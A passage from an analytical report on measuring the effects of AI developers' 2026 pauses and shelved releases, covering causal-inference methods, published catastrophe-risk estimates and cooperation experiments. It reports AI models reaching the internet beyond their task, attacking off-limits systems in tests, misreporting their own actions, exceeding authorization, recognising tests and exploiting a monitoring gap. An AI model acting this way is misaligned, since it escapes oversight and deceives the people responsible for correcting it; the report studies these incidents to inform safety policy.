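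OpenAI used the pause to isolate risky workloads from the internet and from one another, and to extend its monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors. The monitoring could eventually slow the company more than the pause did. On Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, a developer that monitored all its research this way would work about 9% more slowly and lose more than two weeks within six months. OpenAI monitors only part of its work, so its slowdown is smaller, but it continues after training resumes.

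OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack off-limits systems 56% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's alignment to several long-running lines of work, so the pause explains at most part of the improvement. The result may also overstate how well Astra behaves, because safety testers found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested, as Rodriguez (2026) points out on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

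### The September pause

Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited weak network filtering to consult an outside chatbot. The model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, and consulting the chatbot was not part of its task. The monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not, and OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later.

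This happened within weeks of the summer's security work, so that work had evidently left gaps. It still helped, since the monitoring caught the model quickly. Anyone estimating the effect of the summer pause would have been wrong to assume that it had removed the danger of escape or that it had achieved nothing.

OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on 20 September,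 the day of the incident and five days before the public heard of it. OpenAI did not disclose that the pause had ended until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone who relied on the dates of the two announcements would have thought it lasted 28 days.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use, and its maintainers have since released corrected versions. The pause therefore also benefited people with no connection to OpenAI, and a calculation based only on lost training time would leave out that benefit.

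The pause did not affect models that were already finished. Israel National News' *Report: OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* says that OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range in the week of 21 September. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* says that GPT-6.1 Sol followed a few days later at the company's developer conference. OpenAI thus released three models while it was not training its most capable ones. Its customers had no reason to leave, and little use probably moved to other developers.

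Rivals kept to their own schedules in this case too. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began and three days before OpenAI announced it. Google presented Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behavior than in its predecessor. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond what users had authorized. This decision was separate from the training pause, since OpenAI already had the model and judged it unfit for customers.

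OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If it would otherwise have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, shelving that model made customers wait 17 to 47 days longer for a better top model from OpenAI.

That range is about access, and OpenAI's research didn't necessarily fall behind by the same amount. GPT-6.2 Astra might have appeared on 17 November even if GPT-6.1 Astra had been released, in which case the shelving delayed no later model. Or OpenAI might have moved staff to repair the faults and finished GPT-6.2 Astra later as a result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra dates from September, before the shelving, so this comparison doesn't show whether the shelving delayed GPT-6.2 Astra.

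Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both overtook GPT-6 Astra on some measures before OpenAI released its successor, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and GPT-6 Astra about 57, so the new release reduced OpenAI's gap to the leader from about eight points to three. Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra drew level with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index.

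A developer that paused training for 11 days and skipped a release was still at or near the frontier seven weeks after it resumed. This counts against the fear that a short pause would ruin a developer. The pause can also hardly have delayed the frontier, because buyers who wanted the strongest model could get it from Anthropic or Google.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may still have prevented another kind of harm. If OpenAI had released it, customers would have used a model that misreported its own actions. Instead, they used GPT-6 Astra or a rival's model. If GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its authority better than the shelved model did, that harm will never occur, whereas the shelving only postponed harm that depends on capability alone.

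### How a causal effect would be measured

A list of what rivals released during a pause does not show what the pause caused, because they might have released the same things without it. Economists and statisticians have several methods for estimating the effect of a single event, and each works by approximating what would have happened without the event.

An event study compares what happened around a date with what earlier behavior would predict, and researchers often use it on share prices. If a rival's shares rise by more than the wider market explains when a developer announces a pause, investors probably expect the rival to gain business, which could be an early sign of displacement. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares during the pauses of 2026, and Anthropic was not due to go public until November. Google's parent company did, but its share price depends on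 much more than one competitor's training schedule. The method also needs the date on which investors learned the news, and OpenAI gave the length of its summer pause only after it was over.

An interrupted time series fits a trend to the data before the event and looks for a break afterwards. For a capability index, the simplest version is

score = a + b × t + c × D + error,

where t is time in years, b is the normal growth per year, and D is 0 before the pause and 1 after it. The coefficient c is the effect. If a developer stops completely and then resumes at its old pace, its scores follow a parallel line below the old one, and c is minus the growth it missed. If chips that accumulated during the pause let it catch up, the gap closes again and c is correct only for a while.

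A third method builds a comparison from other cases. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal used it to estimate how much terrorism had cost the Basque Country, by combining other Spanish regions into a "synthetic" Basque Country without terrorism. For AI, a researcher would weight the other developers so that their average score matched OpenAI's before the pause. The same weighted average after the pause began would then indicate what OpenAI would have scored without the pause.

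This method assumes that the pause does not affect the comparison group, which is especially doubtful for AI developers. Suppose the pause sets OpenAI back by 0.6 points and lets its rivals gain 0.2. The estimated gap is then 0.8, which overstates the delay. If the rivals instead lose 0.2 because they have fewer of OpenAI's ideas to borrow, the estimated gap is 0.4. Overall progress slows more in the second case, yet the estimate is smaller. The method measures how far OpenAI fell behind its rivals, but averted harm depends on how much all the developers slowed down together.

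### Why a two-week pause doesn't show up

Even a method that accounted for rivals' reactions could detect the effect of a pause only if it were large enough. Epoch AI's index rises by about 15 points a year, so a complete stop of two weeks reduces the gain by 15 × 14/365, or about 0.6 points. The table shows the same calculation for stops of other lengths.

| Length of a complete stop | Loss on the index, in points |
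|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.5 |
| 2 weeks | 0.6 |
| 47 days | 1.9 |
| 4 months | 5.0 |

Epoch AI's revisions to its scores can be several times larger than the effect of a two-week stop. Between two editions, the gap between Meta's new model and the frontier changed by 3.4 points. A single release can change a developer's position by more than that, as when GPT-5.5 Pro opened a lead of 5.8 points.

The uncertainty of each score gives a more exact threshold. A 90% confidence interval six points wide implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the errors in two scores are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Chance is then an unlikely explanation only if the difference exceeds roughly 5 points, which is four months of progress. With this much noise, a researcher would need almost 160 independent two-week pauses to have an 80% chance of detecting their average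 effect.

These figures favor the method because they assume that all progress stopped. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused only part of its training. If half of its progress continued, the expected loss was 0.3 points, and the method would need four times as many pauses.

Faster progress would make a pause easier to detect and set the developer back further. Rodriguez argues that a month's pause puts competitors about a month ahead today, but would put them several months ahead once a rival's AI could do all of that rival's research. If the index rose by 45 points a year, a two-week pause would lose the developer 1.7 points instead of 0.6. But if the paused developer later goes through the same acceleration, it remains one month behind, although the capability gap during that month is larger. Rodriguez's conclusion holds if automated research gives the rival a permanent lead, and she acknowledges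 that nobody knows whether it would.

### Few cases, internal reasons and hidden work

Even with more precise scores, the effects of restraint would be hard to estimate, because the cases in this section come from just two companies and some of them overlap. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during its training pause, so a change in its position that autumn could have resulted from the shelving, the pause, or something else.

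The companies also chose when to hold back, for reasons connected with the outcome. OpenAI named rapid progress in its internal research as one reason for slowing down in August. A developer that pauses because it is moving unusually fast will tend to be ahead of its old trend when it resumes, so a simple before-and-after comparison would show no delay even if the pause delayed it by several weeks. The comparison could also overstate the delay if a developer pauses after an accident that would have disrupted its work anyway, because it would include the disruption from the accident in the pause's effect.

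Outsiders cannot see much of the relevant work. Rivals do not announce when they start training runs, and a paused developer can keep working on data, smaller experiments and unreleased models. OpenAI has published a measure of how well its base models predict text and suggested it as a way to follow progress, as Zvi notes. Outsiders could use such a measure to date a capability before release. However, it would largely miss OpenAI's pauses in summer and autumn, because both were pauses in reinforcement learning, which begins after the base model is trained.

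A researcher could count accidents instead of measuring capability, since the estimate is about harm, but better monitoring distorts the count by uncovering more accidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after a review it began in response to the July incident. A count of reported incidents would therefore rise just when the company was taking more care, and the pause would appear to have increased harm.

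For these reasons, the lack of a visible effect in 2026 is very weak evidence that the pauses had no effect, and equally weak evidence that they had a large one. Anyone making an estimate has to work out the size of the rivals' response from models and general reasoning. The record is useful mainly for ruling out extreme claims, such as that a developer that stops for two weeks drops out of the race.

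### Copying a pause and copying a practice

No rival is publicly known to have stopped training because OpenAI did. There is better evidence that one developer adopted another's safety practice. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would match this. By November OpenAI had announced an arrangement of its own, which Zvi describes as allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

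Altman referred to Anthropic's commitment when he made his own, so this case needs no index or trend line to link the two. But OpenAI might have admitted outside evaluators later without Anthropic's example, because METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, had carried out a pilot review of its internal systems earlier in 2026. Anthropic can claim credit for bringing the practice forward or extending it, but probably not for all of it.

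A practice is easier to copy than a pause because a rival that copies it gives up little of its competitive position. An evaluator inside the company may cause some delay, but the company keeps training in the meantime. A rival that copies a pause gives up the advantage it would have gained from the first developer's pause. OpenAI's quick agreement on evaluators is therefore not a good reason to think it would also have matched a halt in training.

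The calculation also has to treat a matched pause, which delays the work, differently from a matched practice, which can make each month of work less dangerous. Suppose one developer in the three-developer example pauses for two weeks of the 18 months and removes the same fraction of its hazard. This assumption favors the pause, because the developer will do most of the paused work later. The total hazard falls by 0.012, and the risk of catastrophe falls by 0.3 percentage points. All three developers could achieve the same reduction by adopting a practice that lowered each one's hazard by slightly less than 1%.

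It is unknown whether embedded evaluators achieve that. In their pilot review, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

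## How uncertain damage estimates enter the calculation

In the three-developer example so far, each developer has had a fixed hazard. Nobody knows the real hazards, and published estimates of the danger from AI range from below 1% to 75%. Anyone estimating averted harm is uncertain whether a catastrophe will happen, how much it would destroy, and whether one developer's restraint would change its likelihood or severity.

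### When the size of the loss matters

Let P₀ be the probability of catastrophe in the baseline, P₁ the probability with restraint, and D the average loss if a catastrophe happens. Averted harm is (P₀ − P₁) × D and the harm expected in the baseline is P₀ × D, so the fraction of harm averted is

(P₀ − P₁) / P₀.

The damage from a catastrophe, D, cancels out when the harm averted is expressed as a share of the expected harm. A developer's exit that lowers the risk from 75% to 60.3% averts 19.6% of the expected harm, whether the catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone.

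The cancellation fails if restraint also changes the size of the loss. If the exit gave people time to prepare and that made any catastrophe a tenth less destructive, the fraction averted would rise to 27.6%.

D also matters when weighing averted harm against the cost of restraint. Suppose an exit costs everyone affected a total of $10 billion and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 14.7 percentage points. The exit is worth the cost if the catastrophe would cause more than $68 billion in damage. A two-week pause that costs $1 billion and lowers the probability by 0.3 points is worth it only if the damage would exceed about $330 billion.

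Uncertainty about rivals' reactions enters through P₁. If rivals are equally likely to replace all of the developer's hazard or none of it, the exit averts either nothing or 14.7 points, an average of 7.3. Assuming that they replace exactly half gives 6.5 points. The difference is small here, but using an average in place of the possible values causes a larger error when the danger itself is uncertain.

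### What the published estimates cover

The 75% in the example is conditional on a race at full speed, whereas Samotsvety's 25% and the survey medians of 5% and 10% are not. Gan notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, also gave 75% in 2025, for a transition with almost no safety effort.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey that asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage, by late 2030.

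If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts' mean probability of catastrophe was 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% from competition between developers. With "pragmatic mitigations", these fell to about 12%, 12% and 7%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

These percentages can't be added up, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, plausibly belongs to the first two. The second scenario has organisations and governments everywhere taking precautions, so one developer could not achieve the fall of about 10 points for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues describe that scenario only briefly, and acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies.

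The study's definition of catastrophe covers losses of very different sizes, which makes it hard to use for estimating D. US agencies value an avoided death at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations. At that value, a million deaths is a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the study's financial threshold of $100 billion. Two experts who both answer 20% might therefore have expected losses that differ by a factor of a hundred.

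Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite a range of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, with some of the estimates for much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people. They also cite a tournament estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century, which was the median among participating AI experts. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was about 0.4%.

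| Estimate | Method | Probability | Event and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Judgment in a worked scenario | 75% | AI takeover, given a full-speed transition |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | One researcher's judgment | 75% | Misalignment catastrophe, given almost no safety effort |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Combined judgments of 11 forecasters | 25% | AI takeover by 2100, given no earlier catastrophe |
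| AI researchers, 2023 and 2024 | Surveys, medians | 5% and 10% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Medians of AI experts and superforecasters | 3% and 0.4% | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 answers | Delphi study, mean | 21.5% | A million deaths or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030, given current practices |

Models of particular kinds of misuse come closer to explaining how a loss would arise. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The inputs come from experts and language models simulating experts. Repeatedly drawing random values for these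 inputs produces a range of results that reflects the uncertainty in the inputs.

For biological misuse, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on companies' models and screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% implies at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

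None of these sources gives the hazard from a single developer. Even the misuse models only estimate what attackers could do with AI of a given capability, and attackers can use any developer's AI that is capable enough. The Delphi study rated general-purpose developers as highly responsible for almost every risk, but its rating combines their duty and ability to act with how much of the risk they cause, so it can't be used to calculate their share of the hazard.

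An estimator therefore has to assume how the hazard is divided among developers, and keep track of which conditions each figure depends on. Suppose the overall risk is 10%, a race has a 50% chance of happening, and all the danger comes from the race. The risk is then 20% if the race happens, and each of three equal developers has a hazard of 0.074. One developer's exit averts 6.2 percentage points of risk if there is a race, but only 3.1 points overall. Comparing the 6.2 points with the overall risk of 10% would make the benefit look twice as large as it is.

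### Why the average hazard gives the wrong answer

Suppose now that the three developers have the same hazard, which is equally likely to be 0.05 or 1.5. These values are illustrative, like the others in the example. In the low case, one developer's exit lowers the total risk from 13.9% to 9.5%, a reduction of 4.4 percentage points. In the high case, it lowers the risk from 98.9% to 95.0%, a reduction of 3.9 points, so the average reduction is 4.1 points.

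Averaging the hazard first and doing the calculation once overstates how much an exit averts. With the mean hazard of 0.775, the result is 11.4 points, nearly three times the correct answer.

The developer has little hazard to remove when the danger is low. When it is high, the developer removes a lot, but the other two developers' systems are enough to cause the catastrophe anyway, which is close to the overdetermination discussed earlier. One developer's exit makes much more difference at a hazard of 0.775, which lies between these extremes. Using the shortcut means assuming that the hazard is certain to be 0.775, a value the estimator considers impossible.

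For three equal developers with a hazard of h each, an exit averts

exp(−2h) − exp(−3h).

This increases with h until h reaches 0.405, the natural logarithm of 1.5, where it peaks at 14.8 points, and then falls towards zero. The example's hazard of 0.462 is near that peak, so the 14.7 points calculated earlier are close to the most that one of three equal developers could avert by leaving if rivals don't react. Someone who is unsure of the hazard, but thinks it is the same for all three, would expect a smaller reduction.

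Averaging probabilities instead of hazards doesn't help. The mean risk across the two cases is 56.4%. Three developers with a hazard of 0.277 each would produce the same risk, and one developer's exit would then reduce it by 13.9 percentage points. A forecaster who is confident that the risk is 56% and one who is torn between 14% and 99% would both answer "56%" in a survey, so the published averages don't distinguish between them, even though their beliefs imply very different benefits from the same exit.

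The harm averted also depends on whether the developers share the uncertainty. If each developer's hazard is independently 0.05 or 1.5, for instance because each uses its own safety methods, an exit averts 14.2 points on average. The exiting developer may then be the only dangerous one, in which case leaving would remove most of the risk.

| Belief about the three hazards | Average risk | Points averted by one exit |
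|---|---|---|
| All certainly 0.775 | 90.2% | 11.4 |
| All certainly 0.277 | 56.4% | 13.9 |
| All 0.05 or all 1.5 | 56.4% | 4.1 |
| Each independently 0.05 or 1.5 | 79.8% | 14.2 |

The size of the loss, D, may also vary with the hazard. If a catastrophe would destroy ten times as much in the high case as in the low one, the exit prevents 4% of the expected harm, rather than the 7% it would prevent if the loss were the same in both. D no longer cancels out, and the percentage falls because most of the expected harm is now in the high case, where the developer can do least to prevent it.

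Gan also varies the productivity of safety research, another uncertain input, and again a pause averts the most risk at intermediate values. If research is three quarters as productive as Gan assumes, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 86% at full speed to 60%. If research is twice as productive as assumed, the pause lowers the risk from 32% to 6%. The pause averts about 26 percentage points in both cases, but 38 points when research is a quarter more productive than assumed. These figures assume that all frontier developers pause and that computing power does not grow during the pause. They suggest that someone could be badly wrong about the level of risk and still be roughly right about how much of it a general pause would avert.

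### Very large losses with small probabilities

In some cases there may be no finite expected loss to use. Suppose a loss of $1 trillion has a probability of 1%, a loss of $10 trillion 0.1%, a loss of $100 trillion 0.01%, and so on. Each possible loss adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so without an upper limit on losses the total is infinite. Statisticians say that a distribution has a fat tail when the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall this slowly.

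In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when experience is limited. People have to infer from a few observations how widely outcomes can vary, and allowing for errors in that inference raises the probability they should assign to extreme outcomes, even if the true distribution has a thin tail. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Together, these imply that society would give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little consumption in the worst outcomes.

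Weitzman capped the loss instead of recommending that everything be spent. The cap was similar to the value that governments place on a life, but for civilisation as a whole, and the right amount of spending then depended heavily on it. He took this as a warning that cost-benefit analyses of catastrophes can depend mainly on assumptions about outcomes nobody has observed.

William Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the expected loss is infinite only under special conditions. Acting on that result would also require unlimited spending against any tiny chance of extinction, such as from an asteroid strike, which nobody does. Robert Pindyck (2011) showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that if the value of an extra dollar has a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or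 more. Society also faces several possible catastrophes and can't spend most of its income on each.

The critics seem right that a fat tail alone can't settle how much to spend. The argument has another weakness when applied to AI restraint, because D multiplies the change in probability whether restraint lowers the risk or raises it. If the loss would be $1,000 trillion, restraint that changes the risk by 0.1 percentage points prevents $1 trillion of expected harm if it lowers the risk and causes the same amount if it raises it. When both are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero however large the loss. A developer that cites the size of the possible loss still has to show that its restraint would probably lower the risk.

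### Uncertain thresholds and cooperation

Uncertainty about the danger can also affect whether others join in. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, both non-binding, and then chose their contributions once.

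The researchers ran four versions, with ten groups in each. In one, they fixed both the threshold and the loss. In the other three, they drew the threshold, the loss or both at random after the players had contributed. A random loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and a random threshold anything from 100 to 200 chips.

| Version | Average group contribution | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
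| Both known | 150.9 chips | 8 avoided the loss |
| Loss uncertain | 155.5 chips | 10 avoided the loss |
| Threshold uncertain | 77.2 chips | 9 were certain to suffer it, 1 had a 93% chance |
| Both uncertain | 79.9 chips | 7 were certain to suffer it, 3 had an 80–91% chance |

Players in the uncertain-threshold version pledged almost 16 chips each and contributed fewer than eight. When the threshold is known and the others are giving their share, a player who gives less causes everyone, including themselves, to lose €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The player who buys it gains an expected €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the ordinary return, but an expensive chip costs €1, so each player does better by leaving it to someone else.

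The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. Giving a full share remains worthwhile, if the others do, as long as the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

X / (c − b),

where X is the loss, c the price of an expensive chip and b the return that each chip pays to every player. In the game this is 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with five threshold ranges centred on 150. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it was between 140 and 160, every group failed. The share of players who contributed at least what they had pledged fell from 98% with a known threshold to 80%, 55%, 46% and 18% as the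 range widened. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those from 2012 exactly, so the two papers probably report the same groups for those conditions.

For AI, the threshold might be the capability at which developers can no longer control their systems. If everyone knew where it lay, developers would have a strong reason to stop just short of it together, even if they disagreed about how bad crossing it would be. Because they don't know, each can tell itself that its next model will probably not cross it. Under the formula, a larger loss widens the range in which cooperation can survive. A loss of €95 would be enough to sustain cooperation for the range of 100 to 200. But developers also profit from advancing, which corresponds to a higher price for each chip and narrows the range.

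A warning in the middle of a game can help. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40, could contribute up to $4 a round, and lost 90% of what remained if the group contributed less than a threshold amount. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In round six, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range was $84 to $156, and others that it was $108 to $132.

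Of the groups that knew the $120 threshold from the start, 90% reached it, compared with 30% of those that never received a warning. The wider warning raised this to only 40%. The narrower one raised it to 70%, although with ten groups in each version that difference could be due to chance. Contributions in the last five rounds rose significantly after the narrower warning, but only two of those ten groups contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

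A developer that pauses and publishes evidence about where control fails might therefore persuade others to cooperate, but vague evidence would probably do little. The experiments are evidence that uncertainty about the threshold weakens cooperation, but they are weaker evidence of how much it would do so among AI companies, because they involved small sums and no player could gain by getting ahead of the others.

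### Waiting for information

Information has value only if it could change a decision. Suppose the three developers' hazards are equally likely to be all 0.05 or all 1.5, and the developers could agree to stop together, with drawbacks as bad as 30 points of catastrophe risk. Stopping averts 56.4 points on average, so without more information they should stop, for a net gain of 26.4 points. A test that revealed which case they were in would let them continue in the low case, where stopping averts only 13.9 points. The test would avoid a net loss of 16.1 points half of the time, so it is worth 8.0 points.

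An imperfect test is worth nothing if the developers would make the same decision whatever it showed. Suppose a test is right 80% of the time. After a reassuring result, there is still a 20% chance that the hazard is high, and stopping would avert 30.9 points on average, slightly more than would be lost by it. The developers would therefore stop even after a reassuring result. If the test is right 90% of the time, stopping after a reassuring result would avert only 22.4 points on average, so the developers would carry on, and the test is worth 3.8 points. Current tests may be much less accurate than this, given that OpenAI's Astra could recognise a test about half the time.

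The same information is almost worthless to a developer deciding whether to leave on its own. Its exit averts 4.4 points in the low case and 3.9 in the high one, so it should usually make the same choice in both. Even a perfect test is worth at most 0.14 points to it, unless the result also persuades its rivals. Information about its own systems is more useful. When the three hazards are independent, its exit averts 1.7 points if its own hazard is low and 26.8 if it is high. If the drawbacks of leaving are equivalent to 10 points, a perfect test of its own systems is worth 4.2.

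The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) made a more general argument for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They showed that when a step can't be undone and more information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, because nobody can recall the copies. A pause is easier to reverse, although the developer may never recover the lead it gives up.

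A pause yields useful information only if someone looks for it, finds it before the developer has to decide, and would not have found it as soon without the pause. OpenAI's September 2026 pause met the first two conditions, because the company used it to look for escape routes. A pause can also delay information, because some dangers may appear only in stronger models, and a developer that doesn't train such models can't observe those dangers directly.

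Learning whether the danger is higher or lower than expected differs from the learning in Gan's model, where safety research makes systems safer at a known rate. A pause can produce both kinds of learning. An estimate should count safer systems as a lower hazard and better information as a chance to make a better decision later.

### The cost of delay

Restraint also delays any benefits of AI. In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest case, consumption grows by 10% a year while AI is in use, and the probability of extinction is about 1% a year. The value of a year of life starts at six times a year's consumption, and society should stop using AI when that value reaches ten times (10% divided by 1%).

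How much extinction risk society should accept depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, the value of life rises slowly enough that society should run AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, society should stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. Jones finds that even the more cautious society should accept much more risk if AI would also lengthen lives, because it would then be trading one risk of death for another.

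Nick Bostrom (2026) develops that point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

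Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a year's delay benefits people alive today if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A smaller reduction is enough if the remaining risk is high, because the people who die during the delay might have died in a catastrophe anyway. Someone who doubts that AI would prevent most deaths, or who also cares about future generations, would accept a longer delay.

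Jones and Bostrom consider delay for the whole world, but one developer's restraint causes much less delay. If rivals keep their pace, it delays the benefits by at most the developer's lead. Rivals who replace the developer's work supply its benefits as well as its dangers, so an estimate that lowers the harm averted to account for this displacement has to lower the loss from delay too.

When sales move to a rival, the developer loses revenue, but customers still get most of what they wanted. A company that weighs the harm it would avert against its lost revenue will therefore hold back less often than a government that counts only what customers and patients lose by waiting.

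## Effects through governments, company policies and safety research

One developer's restraint can also make it more or less likely that a common rule will bind every developer. An estimate should use only the change in that probability. If lawmakers have a 30% chance of passing a rule whether or not the developer holds back, none of the harm the rule would prevent should be credited to the developer's restraint.

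Let q₀ be the probability of a common rule in the baseline and q₁ the probability with restraint. If P₁ is the risk with restraint but no rule, and R is the risk under a rule, the change in probability adds

(q₁ − q₀) × (P₁ − R)

to the averted harm. The developer's direct effect then counts only in the cases where no rule would have arrived anyway, so an estimate has to multiply it by 1 − q₀.

A short pause leaves P₁ close to the example's 75%, and Gan's best common rule lowers the risk to 6%. Each percentage point that the pause adds to the probability of such a rule therefore averts about 0.7 points of risk, more than twice the 0.3 points that a two-week pause averts directly. A weaker rule that allows at most twelve months of delay leaves a risk of 47%, so each added point of probability averts only 0.3 points. Restraint can also lower the probability of a rule, if it reduces the influence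 that the developer would have used to get one passed.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, it withdrew that commitment for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

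Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. In June 2026 it added that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new policy inside Anthropic, has pointed out that the older versions had always been conditional. In them, Anthropic warned that it might revise its commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

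The June claim is roughly right if the danger depends on who first reaches a capability, because Anthropic and OpenAI were only about three weeks apart that summer. But if each developer adds its own hazard, a developer that exits removes its hazard no matter who leads afterwards.

The effect on safety research could still reverse this. In the three-developer example, the hazard of the two remaining developers would have to rise by half to cancel the benefit of the third's exit. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard by 0.36, so losing nearly five months of safety progress would raise it by that much. A developer that says it must stay at the frontier for the sake of its safety research is therefore claiming, in this example, that the research saves its rivals about five months. Researchers could test that claim by tracing which of the rivals' safety methods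 came from the developer, and how long the rivals took to produce similar methods when they didn't copy them.

### "Against SURA"

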